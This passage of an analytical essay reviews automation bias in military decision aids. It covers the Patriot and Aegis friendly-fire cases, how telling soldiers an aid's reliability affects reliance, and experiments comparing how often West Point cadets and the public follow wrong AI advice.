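At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. Suppose a system recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. The real proportion was of the same order. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Even if the system almost never confuses aircraft with missiles, a crew told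 this could still trust an alarm too much. This is the same base-rate neglect as in the medical-test problem. A display could counter it by showing the crew how much friendly traffic was nearby.

Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust the software. The board found that this approach suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. It called for more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training. It also blamed failures of identification friend or foe systems and poor data sharing between air-defence systems. An operator with more authority but the same missing data might still have approved both shots.

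The Army's software upgrade addressed many of the system's faults, and a new coordination centre, similar in concept to a warship's combat information centre, was meant to give commanders a fuller picture. Hawley took part in the operational test and reports that friendly-fire engagements like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still too frequent. The crews had not met their training objectives before the test, so it could not separate the effect of the new design from that of poor preparation.

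### The Army and the Navy compared

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation's rules can create or restrain automation bias. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the identification friend or foe equipment may be faulty.

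Since the two systems offer nearly the same modes, comparing them cannot show what a different level of automation would do. CSET presents the comparison as a lesson about organisations, not design. The two cases are only loosely comparable even for that purpose, because much else differed. The Army ran Patriot engagements with two people in a van, while a cruiser has a roomful of people. Patriot's assigned task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could fire on other threats only in self-defence. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything in the air. Kahn and colleagues also give no count of engagements from which to calculate either system's error rate.

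The Navy manual is also less cautious than it first appears. Its rule for crews who are short of time is to assume that a contact without a correct IFF reply is an enemy. A sailor following that rule would probably have fired on the Tornado.

Something similar happened in the Red Sea in December 2024, a month after CSET published its comparison. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was protecting and narrowly missed a second. Both airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the carrier's escorts. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two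 jets were tagged "unknown".

The ship's IFF and its data link with other units had failed repeatedly, but the sailors on watch did not know IFF was down. Navy officials later said that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. The investigators still concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given the information available. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that colleagues did not press their doubts hard enough.

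So a service that prefers human decisions also fired on its own aircraft. As with the Tornado, the people who depended on IFF did not know it had failed. A designer could address this without changing the level of automation by making the display distinguish "no reply" from "equipment not working". For aircraft, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry similarly recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a transponder test with a control authority after each take-off.

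### What more human control costs

After the loss of the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in effect removed Patriot from the fight, because crews often have too little time to request approval when a ballistic missile is incoming. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done. Despite his criticisms, Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation is necessary against a large salvo, because operators who trusted the machine too little and tried to approve each step could not keep up.

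The Navy can send a Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile to a new target after launch, and a controller with several in the air has to choose which one to divert. A computer can rank the missiles instantly, but only on the factors its designers included. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studied this task, argued in a 2004 paper on automation bias in time-critical decision support that high levels of automation suit rigid tasks in which the machine rarely fails. For tasks whose constraints keep changing, she advised automating the repetitive work and keeping the operator active in the decision, because people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution.

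In a 2022 experiment, *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants identified targets in a simulated surveillance mission with several drones, at four levels of automation: manual control, advice, consent and veto. They performed better and reported less stress and workload under consent and veto than under manual control and advice, the two levels that keep people more active. One participant complained that with advice alone "I still have to manually check the picture". Those checks take time, but they would also catch a wrong label.

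Moving from consent to veto slightly increased stress, and some participants disliked reviewing choices they had not made. Since the performance gap was between advice and consent, a designer could apparently get most of the benefit while still requiring approval. That holds for drone images, where the decision can wait, but it may not hold for an incoming missile. A better average score is also weak evidence of reduced bias, because when the machine's mistakes are rare, the score can rise even if people catch fewer of them.

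Newer work gives another reason to hesitate before removing the machine's recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had people manage simulated uncrewed vehicles with or without recommendations, and with different amounts of supporting information. Participants decided faster and more accurately with recommendations. Extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had predicted it would help most without one, and participants seemed to study it more closely then. An operator given only the data may therefore work harder without deciding better, which counts against the simplest version of the Navy's policy of supporting decisions without automating them.

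These results support the older finding that more automation helps on average, but they do not test the older warning about what people do under consent or veto when the machine is wrong. The participants may also be a poor guide to how trained crews would behave. In a closely related experiment, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), the participants were 73 undergraduates, who each chose between two vehicles on 150 missions. The effect of automation level probably also depends on other features of the aid. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) draws on a model by Wickens and colleagues in which people's dependence on an aid varies with its reliability, the difficulty of the problem, how well users can see what the aid is doing, and whether it only diagnoses or also recommends an action.

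Designers can also divide a task between the crew and the machine instead of choosing one level of automation for all of it. Agbeyibor (2024) tested three arrangements for a surveillance crew working with an autonomous pilot. Crews disliked the one in which the AI could reject their instructions, partly because it gave no explanation. They clearly preferred the one in which they navigated and the AI kept the aircraft out of range of enemy weapons, which freed them to plan further ahead. This preference does not show that the arrangement improved accuracy, but the division is sensible because the machine takes over a narrow task that needs constant attention while the crew still decides where to go.

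The level of automation could also change during a mission. In adaptive automation the machine changes the level, for example when the operator's workload rises, while in adaptable automation the operator changes it. A Patriot battery could require the operator's consent to fire while many friendly aircraft were nearby, then switch to firing unless the operator vetoed it when a salvo arrived. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* studies a milder version, in which users choose how much the aid explains and its authority stays the same. Changing the authority is riskier because the operator must always know which level is in force, and the tactical director who ordered the launchers to ready in April 2003 apparently did not. A safer version would show the current level beside the firing controls and would not let the computer relax the consent requirement based on its own classification of a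 target.

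## Telling soldiers how reliable a friend-or-foe aid is

In 2003 a Patriot battery's computer counted the Tornado's silent transponder as a sign that the aircraft was a hostile missile. Infantry face the same ambiguity when a combat identification aid, which sends a similar query to people and vehicles on the ground, gets no reply. One simple remedy is to tell soldiers how often the aid is wrong and leave the decision to them. Experiments suggest this can improve how people use an aid, but the effect depends on exactly what they learn about it.

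### Why "unknown" does not mean "enemy"

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of a Defence Research and Development Canada project, describes an aid for individual soldiers. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query to the person in its sights. If that person is a friendly soldier, a transponder on their helmet decodes the query and replies. A reply is strong evidence of a friend, as long as the enemy cannot fake one. The lack of a reply is ambiguous, because the target may be an enemy, a civilian with no transponder, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

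Designers have conveyed this silence to soldiers in different ways. According to DRDC (2009), the Battlefield Combat Identification System, built for vehicles, plays a voice message that the target is unknown. For its own experiments, DRDC simulated a rifle with a light that turned blue for a friend and stayed dark for anyone who was "not a friend". "Not a friend" was accurate in the simulation, where the equipment always worked, but it would be wrong in the field whenever a friend's transponder failed.

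The chance that a silent target is hostile also depends on who is in the area. As an invented example, suppose that 10 per cent of friendly transponders fail to answer and that enemies and civilians never answer. If an area holds E enemies, C civilians and F friends, and a soldier is equally likely to meet any of them, Bayes' theorem gives that chance as E / (E + C + 0.1F).

| Among 1,000 people | Friends common | Friends common, some civilians | Friends rare |
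|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 900 | 800 | 100 |
| Civilians | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Enemies | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| Friends who do not answer | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Everyone who does not answer | 190 | 280 | 910 |
| **Chance that "unknown" is hostile** | **53%** | **36%** | **99%** |

The equipment is equally reliable in all three places, but a target marked "unknown" is about as likely to be a friend as an enemy in one, while its identity is almost certain in another. A soldier who knows only that nine in ten transponders work cannot tell these situations apart.

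What the soldier can see also changes the odds, so the aid's answer is one piece of evidence to combine with others. Suppose the target in the first column carries a type of rifle that 80 per cent of enemies and 10 per cent of friends carry. Then 80 of the 100 silent enemies and nine of the 90 silent friends would carry it, so the chance that this target is hostile rises to about 90 per cent.

Soldiers also have their own estimate of how common enemies are, and a briefing can distort it. In another of the project's experiments, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. According to Bryant, they reported more hostile contacts when their instructions mentioned a general threat. They did not become significantly better at recognising real enemies, and they misidentified friends and neutrals marginally more often.

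### What an unreliable aid does to shooting

A working aid can be very useful. DRDC had 24 volunteers, mostly its own staff and students, guard a simulated checkpoint with the rifle light, a handheld map of friendly positions, or neither. They shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends with either aid than without one.

In Kogler's *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), twelve participants used a rifle-mounted identification system that was 100 or 60 per cent reliable. Its reliability had a large effect on how many friendly targets they engaged (p < .001) but no significant effect on how many threats they missed. The size of the effect on friendly targets varied with visibility.

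People do not necessarily notice when an aid is unreliable. In the two experiments of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants identified simulated targets as enemies or civilians and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent, even though they were more willing to change wrong answers than right ones.

### Stating one figure

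In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether telling people an aid's true reliability would correct their reliance on it. They needed separate measures of how well a person tells friends from enemies and how ready that person is to shoot in general. Signal detection theory provides both, using the hit rate H (the share of enemies the person shoots) and the false-alarm rate FA (the share of friends the person shoots).

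Sensitivity (d′) is z(H) − z(FA), where H is the proportion of enemies shot, FA is the proportion of friends shot, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who shoots 90 per cent of enemies and 10 per cent of friends has a d′ of about 2.6, while someone who shoots both at the same rate has a d′ of zero. Response bias is a person's readiness to shoot, whether the target is a friend or an enemy. Researchers can calculate the best response bias from the proportion of enemies and the rewards and penalties for each outcome.

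A soldier who gets no reply should need little further evidence before firing in the "friends rare" column above, but much more in the "friends common" column. People who demand too little evidence after an "unknown" are relying on it too heavily, and those who demand too much aren't relying on it enough.

According to Bryant's summary, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves, but telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to use it. But belief in the aid's reliability was only weakly related to use, so a soldier may accept a published figure and still not act on it.

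Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, studied another kind of disclosure, explaining why an aid might make mistakes. In three studies, Cameron University students judged whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill contained a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid gave its own answer. The students at first assumed that the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them.

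Knowing that an aid can mistake a shadow for a person makes a false alarm seem understandable, but it doesn't tell users how often shadows cause false alarms. This explanation can prevent algorithm aversion, where users reject the aid after seeing it make a mistake, while also encouraging automation bias, where they rely on it too much. Telling users how often the aid is wrong at least lets them compare its accuracy with their own.

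Even a frequency can mislead. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people from a Canadian university to find mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It was right on 83 per cent of images at both of its settings, but made different mistakes:

| | Cautious setting | Eager setting |
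|---|---|---|
| False alarms on mine-free images | 12% | 24% |
| Mines missed | 22% | 10% |
| Boxes that contained a mine | 87% | 79% |

The researchers told one group the aid's false-alarm rate and told the other nothing. When the aid was set to report mines more readily, the uninformed group did so too, although mines were no more common. The informed group's readiness to report mines hardly changed, and they trusted the aid more. Disclosing the rate therefore reduced one sign of automation bias, but it did not significantly improve mine detection. Participants averaged 81 and 82 per cent correct with the aid, compared with 84 per cent without it once they had practised. The aid alone would have scored 83 per cent.

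The script that informed participants wrongly gave the false-alarm rate as 24 (or 12) per cent "of the trials". That figure applied only to images without a mine, which were half the total. A manual could make the same mistake.

Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies disclose how often an alert is correct, the figure in the table's last row. Operators want to know this figure, but it depends on how common mines are. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, about 6 per cent of the boxes would be correct at the cautious setting and 4 per cent at the eager one.

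Justin Hollands, who also worked on the 2009 experiment, said in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that people who knew which way an automatic target detector leaned were more likely to identify targets in line with that lean. In the mine study, by contrast, the informed group followed the aid's lean less. Disclosure evidently does not always have the same effect, so designers have to test the exact message with the exact aid. Hollands also reported that people detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whichever way it leaned.

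### Confidence for each target and warnings about conditions

Showing reliability separately for each target might help a soldier judge which answers to doubt in a way that an overall figure cannot. A third experiment in the Canadian project compared ways of showing the reliability of the aid's feedback. According to Bryant, participants told friends from enemies better when a graphic faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one element of the display showed both the identification and its reliability than when separate elements did. A soldier who is aiming has little time to look for a second indicator.

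Showing soldiers an aid's confidence helps only if that confidence matches its real accuracy. Of the targets it labels "hostile, 90 per cent", about 90 in 100 should be hostile. If only 60 are, a soldier who trusts the label will shoot 40 people who are not enemies, with less hesitation than if the system had shown no number. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. An aid that overstates its confidence can therefore weaken the doubt that would have made an operator check.

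A system's confidence labels can also be accurate but of little use. If the system is right 70 per cent of the time and labels every answer "70 per cent", the labels do not help a soldier tell right answers from wrong ones.

A confidence figure that is accurate in one place may be wrong in another. Suppose developers test a classifier where half the contacts are hostile, and find that nine in ten of the contacts it labels "90 per cent likely hostile" are hostile. The army then uses it where one contact in 20 is hostile. If friends and enemies look the same as before, a contact with the same evidence now has a 32 per cent chance of being hostile, but the screen will still show 90 per cent unless somebody updates the calculation. The evidence is nine times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend, so odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19.

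Warnings about conditions avoid false precision, but the user must work out what they imply. DRDC tested such a warning in a second experiment with the handheld map of friendly positions. Volunteers first saw live positions, then, without knowing it, positions that were ten seconds old, then the same delay with a warning, and finally live positions again. They shot significantly more friends both times the positions were delayed, and the warning made no detectable difference (p = .82). They still shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies.

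The warned trials always came after the unwarned ones, which weakens the comparison, although practice should have improved performance in the later trials. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation because performance recovered when live positions returned. More probably, the volunteers knew that the dots were out of date but could not work out where their colleagues had gone. A map could instead draw a circle around each dot to show how far that soldier could have moved in ten seconds.

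*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used an even vaguer form of disclosure, telling West Point cadets how far developers had tested a system.

### What newer experiments change

Recent work gives less reason to expect much from a single accuracy figure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone and were right 37.0 per cent of the time. They then saw answers from an AI that the researchers said had been about 76 per cent accurate in the past, but their score rose only to 49.8 per cent. Unless the AI did unusually badly on these questions, they would have done much better by copying it. Explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate. Judging by the test statistics, there were only about 27 participants, but the gap between their score and the AI's stated accuracy is large and reflects too little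 reliance on the AI.

Showing users the AI's confidence in each case has had mixed results, according to a review of earlier work in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025). *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that when participants could see the AI's confidence, they agreed with it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Detailed reasoning from the AI did not immediately change how they relied on it.

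*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores made people accept high-confidence answers more often but did not improve their decisions. The AI was unsure about the same cases that people found difficult, so they had no better answer to use instead. By this reasoning, a confidence display is promising for a transponder, because a soldier who gets no reply can check the person's uniform, weapon and behaviour, none of which the transponder uses. It is less promising for an image classifier that is unsure because of fog, since the soldier is looking through the same fog.

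Language models can express confidence in words, which creates another problem. The same review reports that hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept an answer, but no more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions about a quarter of a point higher on a 7-point scale when the AI stated high certainty than when it stated low certainty. Whether the AI's advice was correct affected their ratings only a little over half as much.

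An operator's confidence is a poor way to judge a display of the aid's reliability. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small study, participants were more confident without a picture of the forecast's uncertainty than with one, and their confidence was not significantly related to their performance.

There is still little military evidence. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* proposes a method for assessing how much commanders' situational awareness and decisions improve when a display shows the uncertainty in AI-aided target recognition. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) measured detection in a simulated search for undersea threats. Participants' use of the automatic cues was reasonably calibrated, but the cues did not improve their performance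 when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

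## Aircraft identification with West Point cadets and the public

Telling users how reliable an aid is may influence some of them more than others. In two linked experiments, members of the public and cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many US Army officers, did the same aircraft-identification task. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI about half as often as the public did. If the cadets' education explains the difference, armed forces could reduce automation bias by teaching people, without changing the systems.

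### The task and the curve

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as belonging to their own country's forces or to an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the next ten rounds they had ten or seven seconds, and the picture partly or completely hid some features.

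In eight of the nine conditions, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then keep or change their answer. These conditions covered every combination of three factors: whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the survey described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still undergoing them, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. In the ninth condition, participants received no recommendation and could not change their answer. The researchers assigned the conditions at random.

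They mainly measured how often people switched to the other answer. They also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, using quiz questions, exposure to the subject and experience with the technology. They predicted a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They expected people with no background to distrust AI, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserved. As predicted, the estimated chance of switching after advice from an AI rose from 20 per cent for people with the least background to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent for people with the most.

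The fall in switching from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that participants with more AI background chose better or just that they were more stubborn. The advice was right only about half the time, so someone who never switched would avoid every commission error but also miss every correction. Among participants who had scored below 60 per cent in practice, about half the switches corrected a mistake when AI background was low, compared with nearly 70 per cent when it was high. This is evidence of better calibration, but only for the participants who were worst at the task.

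According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate knowledge are the best calibrated, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn, by contrast, found the most switching among people with a moderate AI background and expected the best calibration among those with the most. Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as background, since a person can use AI every day without learning when it fails. The 2026 review also cites a study in which general digital literacy increased trust in medical AI while knowledge of AI itself reduced it.

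### Cadets and the public

Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment at West Point in May 2025 and report the results in *What is Human in Judgment?*. A course director invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

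They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against what they saw. In the harder rounds, the picture could hide a whole feature, so even a careful person might have had no way to tell that the advice was wrong.

| Easier rounds with advice from an AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
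| … as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| … as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| … as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two sets of percentages for wrong advice describe the same behaviour. The lower pair divides the errors by all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. The higher pair comes from a regression limited to rounds in which the AI was wrong. These were about half of the rounds with advice, so the rates roughly double, to 7.8 per cent for the cadets (20 errors in about 258 rounds) and 18.0 per cent for the public (143 in about 796). Adjusting for age, sex, practice score and people's background in and views of AI makes little difference. A commander who wants to know how often operators will accept a wrong recommendation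 needs the higher pair. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for that pair, 4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the public, do not overlap.

The way the researchers counted rounds makes it doubtful that cadets and the public were equally prone to algorithm aversion, or that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, as the figures for correct advice suggest. They say the analysis covers advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the AI would contradict the cadet in only about half of them. The reported total of 516 therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having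 rejected correct advice. On this reading, the share of rounds counted as rejections of correct advice could hardly exceed 50 per cent, and the reported 44 per cent is little guide to aversion.

Whether the cadets were less averse to good advice than the public depends on how accurate each group's first answers were, which the combined count does not show. A rough calculation illustrates this. If the AI was right in 258 of the cadets' rounds, they changed their answer in only 29 of them. But if their first answers were as accurate as during practice (77 per cent), they had just 59 mistakes to correct, so they accepted about half of the corrections. The same calculation for the public, who scored 52 per cent during practice, suggests that they accepted only about a fifth. If both groups' first answers were right 65 per cent of the time, each group accepted about 30 per cent of the corrections.

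### Does training explain the gap?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin infer that military education and exposure to AI probably made the cadets better calibrated, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. All cadets learn the basics of AI and how to use it responsibly, and they know they may one day depend on it in combat. But West Point selects its students rather than admitting them at random, so they may have differed from other people their age before they arrived. Teaching some cadets about AI before the experiment and others afterwards would be a stronger test.

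The two groups also differed in nationality, since the cadets attended an American academy and the public sample came from nine countries. They were surveyed three years apart, and AI chatbots became common in that time. The researchers reply that the aircraft had not changed and that the average person probably still knew little about AI. The unchanged aircraft kept the task equally hard, but people's willingness to take a machine's advice could still have changed. The researchers themselves attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the extra years of exposure.

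Skill at the task is a more serious alternative explanation. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, even with feedback and no time limit. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to that of an adviser who may have had extensive training. The cadets, who scored 77 per cent, had better grounds for keeping theirs. In the 2022 survey, people who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. The cadets' practice scores also cast doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's justification for using the public, which was that there was no reason to expect them to differ from military personnel on this task.

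The gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of skill's effect. Some of the public may also have made less effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* attributes the stronger automation bias among online workers to lower effort.

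Knowledge of AI explains the gap less well. If it protected people from bad advice, participants with more of it should have made fewer errors than others in their own group. In the regression, AI background had no significant relationship with errors once the researchers accounted for group. A straight-line estimate could miss a curved relationship, but the curve from 2022 adds little support for this explanation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that the cadets, who had an average background score of 0.41 compared with the public's 0.25, were further along that curve towards good calibration. In the raw averages from 2022, switching did peak at a score of about 0.22 and decline beyond about 0.31.

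The version of the curve that controls for other characteristics peaks at a higher background score. In Horowitz and Kahn's equation, a background score of B changes the log-odds of switching by 1.289B − 1.547B². The change is greatest at B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average. The two surveys weighted the parts of the score differently, but the original weights would still put the cadets at about 0.39. The controlled curve therefore predicts that the cadets would switch slightly more than the public, but they switched much less.

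The cadets were also less willing than the public to change their answers after advice from a human analyst, and they treated human and AI advisers about equally. This looks more like confidence in their own answers than something they had learned about the limits of AI. That confidence might still come from military training, specifically training in making decisions under pressure.

The experiment leaves out much of what makes automation bias dangerous. It could not measure omission errors, because the adviser never stayed silent about something participants could have noticed themselves. No lives depended on the answers. The survey took a median of 12 minutes and the AI was wrong half the time, whereas complacency develops over long use of a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more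 automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who resists a poor adviser for ten rounds might therefore still defer too readily to a reliable one after using it for six months.

### Training in other experiments

The cadets still accepted wrong advice about one time in 12, which is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's view that training does not prevent automation bias. Earlier experiments suggest that how much training helps depends on the kind of training and the kind of error.

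Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) taught people about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. This training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, whether people worked alone or in pairs. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found the opposite. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an automated alarm and diagnosis system. During training, some experienced failures that the alarm missed, while the researchers only told the others that failures might occur. The first group later made fewer omission errors but followed wrong diagnoses as often as the second.

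Bahner and colleagues' result makes sense if people learn to distrust only the function that failed. Someone who has seen an alarm fail to sound during a fault has reason to watch the gauges, but no new reason to doubt a diagnosis. West Point's teaching may therefore have helped with the commission errors that the cadet experiment measured without making cadets better at noticing aircraft that the system failed to flag.

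Medical trials provide more recent evidence about AI education. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult a version with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3 per cent; after adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The course did not make physicians immune to bad advice, but since everyone had taken it, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. No group worked without AI, so some of the difference may also reflect the loss of three helpful recommendations rather than harm from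 the incorrect ones.

Experience of the task itself does seem to protect people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestions were correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced rated 19.8 per cent correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8 per cent, and even the very experienced only 45.5 per cent. A test with only correct suggestions would have missed the benefit of experience. These results fit the possibility that the cadets resisted bad advice because they were better at recognising aircraft.

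Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made teaching decisions with AI help. When the AI's suggestion was correct, the tutors erred significantly more often than the online workers in three of the four conditions with AI suggestions. This may depend on how good people think they are. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overestimated their own competence tended to discount AI recommendations they should have accepted. Training that increases an operator's confidence faster than their skill could therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

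### What officers say about AI and what they do

Cadets are starting their careers, and the officers who will decide how the Army uses AI are mostly older. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario to estimate the effect of each. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopted a new AI technology. Nine details varied, including the technology's precision, its autonomy, the number of civilians it killed and who regulated it. The officers then rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

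Average trust was 0.70 at the highest precision and 0.59 at the lowest. It was also 0.59 for fully autonomous systems, compared with 0.68 for systems that shared control with people. International regulation increased trust, but which other countries had adopted the technology made no difference. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, reducing trust to 0.47 at their highest level. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

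Lushenko argues that these answers contradict the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. The answers show that officers have discriminating opinions, but not whether they would defer in practice, because no officer received a recommendation, right or wrong, or had to act on one. The scenarios also revealed how many civilians had died and how much the technology had contributed to the mission, which an operator cannot know when deciding whether to accept its advice. Lushenko presents the study as being about strategic decisions, but the officers rated technologies that an army used in battle. Even a sincere opinion may not predict what an officer would authorise. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers may authorise the use of systems they distrust.

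In the cadet experiment, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. But average trust scores across all seven statements about AI were almost the same, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public. These scores did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice, so surveying operators' attitudes is a poor substitute for testing how they respond to bad recommendations.

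*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, comes closer to measuring behaviour. The researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, a much larger military sample than the West Point one. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

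Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but this comparison only measures whether participants preferred human or machine recommendations. Participants who were slightly more cautious with the machine could still have approved too many bad recommendations from both. The cadets showed no clear preference between human and AI advisers, perhaps because labelling a picture of an aircraft feels less serious than approving a strike.

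### What design adds

Of the elements of the West Point experiment, the description of how thoroughly developers had tested the adviser was most like something a designer could change. The cadets' switching rate was 0.085 when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and 0.046 when it described the adviser as still undergoing testing. The rates for the comparison group from the public were nearly the same, at 0.117 and 0.114. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence, meaning that the cadets expected about as much from a system as its testing supported.

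Paying attention to the description would be sensible in service, where testing should give some indication of reliability. In the experiment, however, both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be right, so doing so could not make the cadets more accurate. It made them more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong. If training teaches officers to heed such descriptions, they become more dependent on whoever writes them, and a contractor's exaggerated claim could influence them more than it would an untrained person.

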